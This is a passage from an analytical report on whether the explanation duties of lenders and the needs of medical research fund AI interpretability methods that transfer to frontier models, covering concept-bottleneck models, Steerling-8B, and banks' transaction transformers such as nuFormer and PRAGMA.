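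### What a small, steady market could support

Seven million dollars is small beside the spending of Amazon or Microsoft, but it can sustain a research field. It would employ about 23 researchers for a year at $300,000 each, which is slightly more work than the twenty person-years behind the seL4 proof. It would also be enough to support 70 doctoral students for a year at $100,000 each instead. Many academic fields survive on less, and their members still train successors, maintain free software and remember what has failed before.

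It also matters how steady the money is. A lender's duty to give reasons is fifty years old and doesn't depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Venture funding depends on that enthusiasm, and a specialist company that relies on it may have to grow quickly, change its product or sell itself to a larger company. If a frontier laboratory bought Goodfire, the research might reach frontier models sooner, but the new owner could also stop sharing it. A research community with many modest sources of income would be harder to buy or shut down.

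This argument works in the middle case but fails in the low case, where $200,000 does not pay for even one researcher. It also assumes that the money goes to researchers, which nothing guarantees. Microsoft, which is not a specialist supplier to lenders or hospitals, developed the explainable boosting machine and gave it away. FICO, which earns most of its revenue from lenders, could add almost as much again to its research spending by diverting 5 per cent of what it spends buying back its own shares, but it has little commercial reason to spend that money on methods its competitors could use.

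## What carries over from sector models to general-purpose models

Even $7 million a year from lenders, hospitals and agencies would help frontier developers only if it paid for something that worked on their models. Knowledge can pass between fields through methods, software, people who change jobs, ways of evaluating models, or legal expectations that spread from one product to another. All five have happened in some form, but very few cases began with a lender.

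### The inputs have to mean something

An additive model works because somebody has already decided what its inputs mean. "Late payments" means the same for every applicant, so one curve can describe its effect. The meaning of a word, however, often depends on the words around it. Suppose a program scores how favourable a lender's letter is by adding points for each word, with +2 for "approved", −2 for "refused" and −1 for "not". It gives −3 to "not refused", which is good news, and +1 to "not approved", which is bad news. Extra terms for these two pairs of words would fix the mistakes. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces would have 5 billion possible pairs, and the meaning of a sentence often depends on many words together.

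A language model has to form its own concepts during training, and it stores them in ways nobody chose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply label the neurons one by one. The concepts may also be unfamiliar. One image model identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small model built like a language model learned a kind of addition using Fourier transforms, a technique from signal processing, where a person would carry digits.

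In 2021 a group from Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rich Caruana, published neural additive models, an attempt to improve additive models by fitting each input's curve with a small neural network. They tested the method on data including FICO's credit data and hospital records. So some of the people best placed to bring the method into general-purpose AI knew it well. But it still needed a table with named columns, and it did not become a way to build language models.

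### From knee X-rays to a language model

Another line of research tries to make a network produce its own meaningful inputs. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of named concepts and then calculates its answer from them. In one test on knee X-rays, the network first estimated features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then graded the arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who noticed that the network had missed a bone spur could correct that estimate and get a new grade.

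The X-rays came from a large arthritis study funded by the US government and drug companies. This method therefore benefited from medical research data, though no rule required an explanation.

Koh's design needs someone to label the training examples with every concept, which is feasible for knee X-rays but not for data from the whole internet. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Julius Adebayo and colleagues extended it to models that generate images. They added a second set of concepts without labels, because no fixed list covers everything in a picture. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to text, and its method handled classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples without paying for GPT-4 to label the concepts. In 2025 Ismail, Adebayo and others, many of them at the drug company Genentech, used concept bottlenecks in a model that designs proteins.

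Both also co-wrote the report on Steerling-8B, the language model from Adebayo's company, Guide Labs. This is the clearest case of a method and its inventors moving from a regulated industry towards general-purpose AI. But the drug researchers wanted to control a protein's properties and, unlike lenders, did not have to explain refusals to applicants.

Steerling needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that an opaque language model from the French company Mistral wrote about 500 million tags for passages from 6.6 million documents. Software grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the rest of the training text.

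About 38 per cent of the concepts concern science and 8 per cent medicine. Most of the concepts are topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections. Only eight labels cover categories relevant to alignment (whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend).

The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the concepts by showing nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 concepts and asking them to name the concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses and judged 17 per cent incoherent or noisy. In a later test on 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names slightly higher than names that other people had written. The labels are therefore usable on the whole, but some do not describe a clear concept.

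### How Steerling-8B builds a prediction

Steerling writes by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens. For each blank it goes through these steps:

1. A transformer, the same kind of network that most language models use, reads the text and produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, h.
2. A small network gives each of the 33,732 labelled concepts a score between 0 and 1. Each concept has its own list of numbers, which the model learned in training. The program multiplies each list by the concept's score and adds up the results to get k.
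3. Another small network does the same for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model formed without labels. Their total is u.
4. The program subtracts both totals from the hidden state. What is left over is the residual, r = h − k − u.
5. The final layer computes a score for every token that could fill the blank. This layer is linear, so each score is a sum of separate contributions from k, u and r.

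Suppose the token "mortgage" gets a score of 9.0. The labelled concept "home loans" might contribute 4.1 of this, "consumer law" 1.2, the discovered concepts 2.6 and the residual 1.1. This resembles the additive loan model, but a bank has the applicant's debt figure before it runs the model, while Steerling's transformer has to estimate how far the text is about home loans. That transformer is as opaque as any other, and it holds about 96 per cent of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

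The contributions always add up exactly, but they would do so even if the concepts were useless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Training therefore has to make the model rely on the concepts. It does this by deleting some of the residual at random, often replacing the model's concept scores with the correct labels, and penalising overlap between labelled and discovered concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token.

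Blanking out a word to measure its importance also avoids a weakness of SHAP, one version of which relies on a model's predictions about applicants who do not exist. Steerling was trained on millions of blanks, so text with a blanked-out word resembles its training data.

A lender could not simply copy Steerling's list of concepts into a refusal letter. If the model wrote that an applicant's debts were too high, the list might show that the sentence drew on the concept of consumer credit, but it would not show whether those debts had decided the case.

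### What interpretability cost

To measure the effect of the concept module, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, one with the module and one without, across a roughly thousandfold range of training compute. They did this for ordinary language models, which write one token after another, and for models that fill in blanks. They report that the module raises prediction error by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale.

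The evidence supports the claim that the performance lost to interpretability "does not grow" better than the claim that it is "fixed". In both kinds of model, error fell slightly faster with added computing when the model had concepts. Madsen and colleagues think this is partly an artefact of the full concept library's size relative to small models. The library makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters, but only 4 per cent of Steerling. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' own summary, reports that forecasting Steerling's performance meant extrapolating by another factor of a thousand. The finished model's error was 2.72, against a forecast of 2.61, so it gave the right token a probability roughly 10 per cent lower than expected. Steerling had no opaque counterpart for comparison, so nobody has measured the performance loss at its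 full size.

The company compares Steerling with other developers' models instead. These are average scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Computing used in training, relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 |
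| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling's score is about 11 per cent below the other models' average of 57.8. Guide Labs says that Steerling is ahead of models trained on comparable budgets. It is ahead of Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA. LLaDA is the closest to Steerling in design, because it also fills in blanks, and it scores ten points higher with about twice the computing power.

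The gap is wider after instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling then averages 33.6 on a different set of six tests, while LLaDA averages 54.7. The overlap between labelled and discovered concepts, which the training is supposed to reduce, also nearly doubles at this stage.

Interpretability may not be the main cause of these gaps. The team blanked out too much text late in training and included too little mathematics and code. A short corrective phase raised the average score on the team's own tests by ten points. The paired models are therefore a fairer test of how much interpretability lowers performance, and they suggest that the effect is modest.

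### Whether the concepts drive the answer

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the LessWrong forum, raised the most serious objection soon after the model's release. Training a model until its internal concepts match human labels may produce one that looks interpretable while something else determines its output. Steerling's design rules this out in one respect, because the concept scores feed directly into the final sum and changing one changes the output by a calculable amount. But a concept can affect the output even if its label doesn't describe it accurately.

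Researchers call this problem leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as a concept score that reveals more about the answer than the true concept would. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that carries hidden information about gender. This would particularly concern a lender, because a model could discriminate against women while its explanation mentioned only sport.

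The usual remedies conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unlabelled concepts so that the labelled ones don't have to encode other information. Steerling does this, but unlabelled concepts and residuals also let information bypass the labels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a stricter design that reduces each concept to yes or no, which leaves less room for hidden information but also discards information the model could use.

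Guide Labs answered part of the objection in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). On text the model had not seen, more than 84 per cent of the contribution to each token came from concepts, and removing the residual made little difference on several tests. But the 84 per cent includes the discovered concepts, whose meaning nobody fixed in advance. And when the team experimented with smaller models without a residual, capability fell enough that they kept it.

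Deliberately changing a concept is a better test. The researchers added a concept's list of numbers to the hidden state and checked whether the model wrote about that topic. The first version did not respond to about a third of the less common concepts at any strength. The team then trained the model to respond, and its score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. On a combined measure of topic and writing quality, it scored 1.15, compared with 1.16 for describing the topic in the prompt on the earlier version.

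*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an independent study, tested Steerling and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the models represented the relevant information almost perfectly. The test may have underestimated what the methods can do with Steerling, because it treated all of the model's concepts as medical, when only about one in twelve is. The result still matters because a hospital would want to use the concepts to correct mistakes.

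Steerling is also very small by frontier standards. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, used 500 times as much computing, and today's frontier models presumably use far more. Steerling's main training run took 161,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $320,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A specialist company can therefore afford to show that the method works at this size, but only a company with much more computing can test it at the frontier.

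### Medical science as a customer

Goodfire's work in biology is the best evidence that someone outside the AI industry values techniques that apply to any neural network. Goodfire found that Prima Mente's Alzheimer's model relies mainly on the length of DNA fragments in the blood. Scientists can now test that length directly as a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease, perhaps with a formula as simple as a scorecard. They also have to rule out the possibility that the differences in length come from how clinics handle blood samples, which can change the fragments.

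Goodfire is also working with the Mayo Clinic on models trained on genomes. It hopes to find biological relationships that the models have learned but people haven't noticed, and to check predictions for bias and false patterns. The announcement doesn't mention a regulator or any requirement to provide explanations. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says that many clinical uses are blocked because the models lack a connection to real-world understanding. The announcement discloses that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology, but not how much Mayo is paying, if anything.

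Regulation probably had little to do with either project. The FDA's exemption for advice that doctors can check probably wouldn't cover a test that reads patterns in DNA, so it offers no reward for interpretability here. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic test still has to persuade the FDA, doctors and insurers that the test works, and a known biological cause may help. But scientists would want to know what the model had found even if nobody required it.

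So far, techniques seem to have been transferred mostly from language models to biology. Goodfire published work on the language model Llama 3 in September 2024, and its first work on the genome model Evo 2 followed in February 2025. Neither medical project is evidence of transfer in the other direction, which would require Goodfire to develop a technique on DNA and then use it on a language model. The projects could still matter to frontier AI by helping to keep together a team of specialists, which OpenAI approached when it wanted to know why its own systems had misbehaved.

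### Where the frontier laboratories' methods came from

The history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that frontier laboratories would have nearly the same tools for understanding their models even if no law had ever required lenders to give reasons.

Sparse autoencoders, the laboratories' main tool for finding features, grew out of sparse coding. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a well-known version of sparse coding in 1996, while trying to explain how the brain's visual system represents natural scenes. The idea of tracing circuits came from Chris Olah and his colleagues, who made pictures of what the neurons in image models respond to. Olah did this work at Google and then at OpenAI, before helping to found Anthropic. Other researchers moved on to language models, and by 2024 sparse autoencoders were finding features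 in commercial ones.

Universities and their funders paid for the early work, AI companies paid for most of the later work, and philanthropy also contributed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put together Sharkey and colleagues' review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy funded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Sharkey, Barez and their co-authors work at universities, AI companies and research organisations, and none of them lists a bank, a credit bureau or a hospital as an employer.

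This history shows where the ideas came from, but it is weaker evidence of why laboratories funded the research. A laboratory might have hired more interpretability researchers because it expected to sell to banks, without saying so in its papers. Amodei's statement that the work had no commercial value for its first four years makes this motive unlikely for Anthropic's early research, but does not rule it out for the research Anthropic funds now.

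Some developers have also begun to change how they train models, without prompting from lenders. In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all of their connections set to zero, which made their circuits easier to trace. Barez and colleagues review this kind of training and list many faults in sparse autoencoders, such as duplicated features and results that change between training runs. They think it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses. The laboratories therefore still need better methods, but a supplier of credit models could meet that need only with a method that works on transformers.

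### Software, people and procedures

Explanation software has spread more widely than interpretable models have. Scott Lundberg developed SHAP at the University of Washington, where he also worked with anaesthetists on a system that warned them when a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall, and explained why. SHAP is now a standard tool for explaining many kinds of opaque models. Google researchers published another explanation method, integrated gradients, in 2017. They tried it on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage from diabetes, and Guide Labs now uses it to show which words in a prompt influenced Steerling.

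Developers can add both tools without changing the model, so the tools spread easily and make opaque models easier to sell. They are less useful for language models than for models that use tabular data. SHAP already needs computational shortcuts for a table with thirty inputs, and a long prompt can contain thousands of words.

People who built these tools have gone on to study frontier models. Lundberg and Harsha Nori, who led the development of Microsoft's explainable boosting machine software, co-wrote the company's 2023 study of an early version of GPT-4. The group could not look inside the model, so they asked GPT-4 to explain its answers and checked whether the explanations predicted how it would answer similar questions. Sometimes they did not. The study took up a question from Lundberg and Nori's earlier work but made little use of the tools they had built.

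Examples of staff moving in the other direction, from frontier laboratories to specialist companies, are at least as easy to find. Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher whose work interested Sam Altman, had studied circuits with Olah at OpenAI. Specialist companies hire from frontier laboratories because people learn there how to analyse the internal workings of large models. A validator who has spent ten years checking credit models knows a great deal about misleading data, but would have to learn this skill from the beginning.

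Evaluation practices are easier to copy because they don't depend on how a model works. In 2019 a group at Google proposed model cards, short documents that report how well a model performs for different groups of people. They drew partly on the history of medicine, where drug trials had often left out women. Frontier companies now publish much longer versions with their models. Anthropic based the safety levels in its 2023 policy for dangerous capabilities on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. Some frontier companies also arrange outside testing that resembles banks' independent model validation, though they may not have got the idea from banks.

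Legal expectations have spread to general-purpose models mainly as documentation requirements. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of these models to give companies that build on them documentation that helps them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties. A firm that builds a credit system on a frontier model could therefore ask the developer for more information. But the Act does not require the developer to explain why the model gave a particular answer, so the developer's duty is weaker than the lender's duty to give reasons for its decisions.

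### Why selling explanations teaches so little

Learning by doing requires a supplier to find out when its product has failed. Lenders find out whether their predictions were right when borrowers repay or default, but they rarely find out whether their explanations were true, because applicants cannot tell when a stated reason is false and the lender's results look the same either way. A supplier could therefore sell explanations for years without learning how many were false, unless validators or examiners compared them with the model.

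In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) find a similar problem in research. They describe a cycle in which researchers have little incentive to show that their methods are useful, so the methods go untested, and the few that people use produce little feedback. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without asking for an application, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. In 2025 several of them organised a workshop on interpretability that people can act on. Even there, 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted drew a complaint from at least one reviewer about a lack of practical use.

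Interpretability methods take expertise that most outsiders don't have, and on some tasks simpler alternatives do better. AxBench, a benchmark, found that prompting or further training often controls a language model better than these methods do. Most of them also need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which a hospital doesn't have if it rents a frontier model over the internet. Its doctors may notice strange answers, but the hospital cannot trace them to a cause inside the model, and the developer learns only what the hospital reports.

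Orgad and colleagues point out that a clinician's complaints about unreliable explanations could show engineers where a model goes wrong. This works only if the clinician can tell that an explanation is wrong and the engineer has access to the model. Prima Mente and Goodfire met both conditions because they could examine the model and then check fragment length against biology. Most lenders have full access to their own scoring models but can't independently check the reasons given for a score. Most hospitals lack access to the models they use, although their doctors could check the explanations.

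### The outcome for each channel

The four outcomes from the history of niches apply here too, but a method can succeed in a small model and still be isolated from the frontier. Steerling is an example. Guide Labs is attempting substitution, since it wants developers to build their models differently, but frontier companies have not visibly adopted its design.

| Channel | Best documented case | What reached general-purpose AI | Outcome so far |
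|---|---|---|---|
| Additive methods | Neural additive models, tested on credit and hospital data | Nothing that works on language | Isolation |
| Concept methods | Knee X-rays, then proteins, then Steerling-8B | One small language model | Isolation, with substitution as the aim |
| Software | SHAP and integrated gradients | Explanation tools added to opaque models | Incorporation |
| Trained people | Lundberg and Nori's work on GPT-4 | Questions about whether explanations are true | Translation |
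| Evaluation practice | Model cards | Published results for different groups of people | Translation |
| Legal expectations | Documentation duties in the AI Act | Information for companies that build on a model | Translation, in a weak form |

Medicine and biology account for most of the cases that made any progress, and they contributed mainly data and scientific questions. Lending contributed test data and a reason to buy explanation software. The difference may be that biologists often don't know the answer and hope the model has found it, which makes looking inside the model worth paying for. A lender already knows what a missed payment is and needs only enough information to complete the letter explaining a refusal.

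## Opaque foundation models entering the protected sectors

Lenders have adopted a good deal from frontier AI, though little of what they have learned has reached frontier developers. Two digital banks, Nubank of Brazil and Revolut of Britain, have trained transformers on their customers' transactions. Nubank already uses its model in credit decisions for more than 100 million people. If such models replace scorecards and GAMs, the protected market for interpretable AI may shrink before anyone has learned much from it.

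### From a bank statement to an embedding

A conventional credit model never sees a customer's individual transactions. Analysts first condense them into named facts, such as average monthly spending, and the model scores the facts. Nubank's model, nuFormer, reads the transactions directly. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describe how it works:

1. A program turns each transaction into tokens. A supermarket purchase on Friday 6 March becomes one token for money going out, one for the size of the payment (in one of 21 bands), one each for March, the 6th and Friday, and a few for pieces of the shop's name. The average transaction takes 14 tokens.
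2. The program puts the customer's transactions in order. The model can read 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 146 transactions.
3. In pre-training, the transformer practises predicting the next token in these histories, much as a language model predicts the next word. It picks up patterns such as a monthly salary without anyone telling it who defaulted.
4. The transformer's output at the last token is a list of 1,024 numbers. This is the customer's embedding, a summary of the history in a form that other models can use.
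5. A second network processes 291 conventional facts, including credit bureau scores. A small final network combines the result with the embedding and estimates the chance that the customer will be seriously late on a payment six months later.

Revolut's model, PRAGMA, learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting what comes next. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports training versions with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include payments, trades, messages from the bank and the screens customers opened in the app.

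PRAGMA can also work without a complicated final network. In some tests, the final model was a logistic regression, the method behind ordinary scorecards, fitted to embeddings from the unchanged transformer.

### What the two banks report

nuFormer's AUC was 1.25 per cent higher than that of Nubank's existing boosted-tree model, which used only the conventional facts. Nubank doesn't publish the AUC itself, but if the old figure was 0.750, the new one would be 0.759, and nuFormer would correctly order about one more pair of borrowers in every 100. Braithwaite and colleagues say the 1.25 per cent gain is three times that of a typical successful upgrade.

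Nubank (2026) has since announced a 70 per cent reduction in risk "for an equivalent population" compared with previous generations of models. The announcement doesn't define risk or specify the population or the earlier models, so outsiders can't check the figure. The bank's write-offs stayed at 2.8 to 2.9 per cent of its loans in late 2025, which is compatible with a large improvement if the bank used the better model to lend more.

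Revolut reports larger gains on credit scoring, though only from tests on past data. The largest version of PRAGMA, after some further training for the task, raised AUC by 12.4 per cent over Revolut's own baseline. It raised PR-AUC, which measures how well a model identifies the few borrowers who default, by 130.2 per cent. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the default rate, so a gain this large may start from a low base, for example from 0.10 to 0.23. The AUC gain is ten times Nubank's, which suggests that Revolut's earlier model was easier to beat.

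A plain logistic regression on the embeddings did nearly as well, with a gain in AUC of about 10.7 per cent after dividing out the effect of the further training. A bank could therefore use a transparent formula as its final step and keep most of the extra accuracy.

Conventional facts remain useful. In a smaller test, Braithwaite and colleagues found that AUC fell by 0.96 per cent when nuFormer had only the conventional facts, and by 2.83 per cent when it had only the transactions. A lender that accepted only named inputs would lose about 1 per cent of its AUC in this case. PRAGMA scored 47.1 per cent lower than Revolut's existing system at detecting money laundering, because it reads each customer's history separately and misses links between customers.

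The banks have used the transformer's design more than they have used frontier models. Nubank tried starting from Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, and got slightly worse results than with a model trained from scratch on transactions. Revolut had more success with a pre-trained language model that read only the text fields. Adding it raised PRAGMA's PR-AUC on credit scoring by 16.1 per cent, but Revolut left it out of the standard version because it slowed training.

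### What the banks owe their customers

Neither paper discusses how the bank would explain a refusal. Braithwaite and colleagues describe the older method, with its hand-made facts, as "relatively interpretable", but don't consider what a customer loses when a bank gives it up. They could drop 90 per cent of the hand-made transaction facts that nuFormer had made redundant. Those are the facts a bank would normally cite as reasons. Nubank mentions in a post about the model that there are several rounds of validation before release, to meet regulations and internal standards. Ostroukhov and colleagues note that regulation limits which inputs a bank may use for some decisions.

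In its paper, Nubank doesn't name the market where nuFormer serves 100 million people, but only Brazil has that many Nubank customers. Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of a fully automated credit decision, though it doesn't require a person to carry out the review. They can also ask for clear information about the decision's criteria and procedures. The company may withhold trade secrets, in which case the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

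Revolut's customers in the European Union have the rights the Court of Justice set out in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases. Britain loosened its version of these rules in 2025, but people there can still contest important automated decisions and ask for human intervention. No rule in Brazil, Britain or the EU forbids banks from using embeddings.

Braithwaite and colleagues tested nuFormer on its main task, decisions to raise credit limits, and Nubank runs the model on its whole customer base every day. In the United States, a lender must give reasons when it refuses a customer's request for a higher limit, but not when it never offers her one. A lender there could therefore use an opaque model to choose which customers to offer increases, and would have to explain its decisions only to those who request an increase and are refused.

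### A correct explanation that no applicant can use

Suppose a bank scores embeddings with a logistic regression, and each embedding has four numbers instead of 1,024. A woman applies for a credit card. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20 per cent.

| Part of the embedding | Her value | Weight | Contribution to log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.40 |
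| Number 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | +0.90 |
| Number 2 | −0.8 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Number 3 | 2.0 | 0.35 | +0.70 |
| Number 4 | −0.5 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | −1.00 |

Her estimated risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.00), or 27 per cent, so the bank refuses her. The calculation is as transparent as a scorecard, and the two main reasons for the refusal are exact: numbers 1 and 3 were too high. But she can't act on these reasons. She can't dispute or lower number 1, for example, because nobody at the bank knows what it means.

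These reasons are also arbitrary. The bank could store the sum and difference of numbers 1 and 3 instead of the numbers themselves. For this applicant, the sum is 3.5 and the difference is −0.5. With weights of 0.475 and 0.125, they contribute +1.66 and −0.06, which again adds up to 1.60. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but this woman would now have one dominant reason instead of two similar ones. A scorecard doesn't have this problem, because debt and income each mean something separately and nobody would replace them with their sum and difference.

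### What the lender could do about it

One remedy is to change the history and run the model again. The bank might delete the woman's three recent cash advances, recompute her embedding and find that number 1 has fallen to 0.7 and number 3 to 1.4. Her total would then be −1.69 and her risk 16 per cent, low enough for approval. The bank can tell her that it would have approved her without the cash advances, which she can understand and act on. The Court of Justice suggested this form of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

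Computing power is no obstacle. Nubank scores its customers in about five hours on 60 processors, so each processor handles some 90 customers a second. At that rate, a bank could rescore a million refused applicants 20 times each, removing a different kind of transaction each time, in about 60 processor-hours. This would cost about $120 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour.

The edited history may not resemble any real one. If the bank deletes the cash advances but leaves in the repayments, the model scores a customer who repays money she never borrowed. One version of SHAP has the same weakness. The bank also chooses which transactions to group and remove, so it could miss the real cause or avoid looking for it. The cause might be that she opened the app's loan page six times in one night, which few banks would want to state in a letter.

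Another remedy is to have the transformer predict named quantities and feed them to a conventional scoring model. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes such a system at Slope, which lends to small businesses. A language model first labels each transaction with the payer and the type of payment. A small transformer then estimates, for each payer or supplier, the number of days until the next payment, its size, and the probability that payments have stopped. Slope's existing credit models use these forecasts as inputs.

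Wu and Huang chose this design partly because they consider general-purpose embeddings "opaque to credit policy". A lender could base a refusal on a statement such as "payments from your largest customer appear to have stopped", which the business owner can contradict if she has a new contract. The design resembles the knee X-ray model that identified bone spurs before grading arthritis. The forecast has a clear meaning, and only the way the transformer produces it remains opaque.

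The forecasts also provide feedback that explanations usually lack. If the system predicts a payment within 30 days, the lender will know a month later whether it came. The lender can therefore find errors in the step that supplies the reasons, and the supplier could improve the system as lenders use it.

Compared with an older mathematical method for finding regular payments, the new forecasts let Slope approve 18.2 per cent more applicants at the same loss rate in a test on real applications. Nobody has shown how much accuracy Slope gives up by not using an embedding.

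### Pre-trained models for loan tables

Other lenders don't have billions of transactions, so they may never train a transformer on them. They could use a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN-3, which needs only a table of the lender's past loans. The inputs are still named variables, but the calculation passes through a large network that nobody at the lender has trained.

Baesens and colleagues found that these models slightly outperformed boosted trees on ordinary loan data. The lead grew when the researchers made defaults rarer by gradually removing defaulted borrowers from six large datasets.

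| Average AUC | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets, 15% default | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Six datasets, 0.25% default | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabICLv2 is another tabular foundation model, and CatBoost combines decision trees. At the lowest default rate, CatBoost did worse than logistic regression, while the foundation models did much better than both. The researchers made defaults scarce artificially, so a portfolio where defaults are naturally rare might give different results. Still, lenders with little data on defaults have long relied on simple models and expert judgment, and they now have an opaque alternative that needs no tuning.

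The foundation models' advantage was greater in predicting how much of a loan the bank loses after a default. TabPFN-3 explained 53.7 per cent of the variation in losses on average, and CatBoost 48.7 per cent. Banks use these predictions to set aside money for losses and calculate how much capital to hold, and do not have to explain them to borrowers. So in this study the opaque models gained most on a task where no duty to explain protects interpretable models.

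Tabular foundation models create a new problem for explaining loan refusals, because their predictions depend on which past loans the bank supplies. If a bank replaces last year's loans with this year's, the main reason for an applicant's refusal may change from debt to credit history, even though the model has not been retrained. Baesens and colleagues want validators to check whether the reasons given for a model's predictions stay stable when the supplied loans change. They also ask whether those reasons reflect the bank's own borrowers or patterns from pre-training, which for most of these models used only artificial data.

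These models could also take business from the specialist suppliers that the hopeful claim relies on. Baesens and colleagues expect that if everyone can get good predictions, parts of model development will become a commodity. A scoring firm would then find it harder to charge for its experience in fitting credit models, interpretable or not.

### Foundation models with a readable last step

Some researchers are trying to make tabular foundation models interpretable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified one so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

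prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and the weights w add up to 1. If the model gives four past borrowers weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third defaulted, the new applicant's estimated risk is 0.4 + 0.2, or 60 per cent. The researchers also measure how many past cases a prediction effectively depends on, because nobody can review an average over 10,000 borrowers. They report that their models performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models on 55 datasets.

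A validator could learn a lot from this. If the four borrowers all ran restaurants during the pandemic, she might doubt that they are a good basis for judging a dentist applying today. The applicant would learn much less, because a bank can't show her other customers' files and "you resemble people who defaulted" is not a specific reason. The network also measures resemblance by comparing embeddings, so the prediction still depends mostly on the opaque part of the model.

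An additive foundation model would suit lenders better than an opaque one. Miftachov and colleagues describe GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that reads a table and produces one curve per input, without the thousands of small steps that an explainable boosting machine needs. A bank could use those curves to write letters explaining credit decisions, as it would with any generalized additive model (GAM). Rich Caruana and Harsha Nori, who had both worked on earlier additive models, helped develop GAMformer. Like other additive models, it is weaker where inputs interact.

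Lenders appear to have provided little of the funding for either project. Miftachov did the work during an internship at Amazon, and Caruana and Nori worked at Microsoft. Lenders may end up with interpretable foundation models because technology companies and universities built them for tabular data in general.

### What surveys of financial firms count

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI and that foundation models made up 17 per cent of all uses. Forty-six per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely.

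The next survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, and generative AI accounted for 56 per cent of their systems. These figures do not show that foundation models tripled their share, because the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys, and because generative AI and foundation models are different categories. A chatbot belongs to both, but PRAGMA is a foundation model that generates nothing. Even so, firms have clearly adopted a great many general-purpose models in two years.

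Most of this adoption seems to be in areas where firms do not have to explain their decisions to outsiders. Operations and IT account for about 31 per cent of systems, more than any other area. Among the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents, 80 per cent used them to support staff decisions. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to within a year, for any of the sensitive tasks in the survey, such as approving customer outcomes or making payments.

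The survey contains some evidence of demand for interpretability. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying such systems for 34 per cent of respondents. A frontier company that could show banks how its models work might win some of these customers, as Amodei hopes. But more respondents, 40 per cent, named security and resilience as a major constraint, and a supplier can improve those without making its model easier to understand.

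Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* puts worldwide use of AI for credit risk modelling at 54 per cent. It also found that 63 per cent of industry respondents used internal workflows built on outside companies' foundation models. These figures don't measure how many firms let a foundation model assess borrowers, because a bank can use a boosted-tree model for credit and a language model for email.

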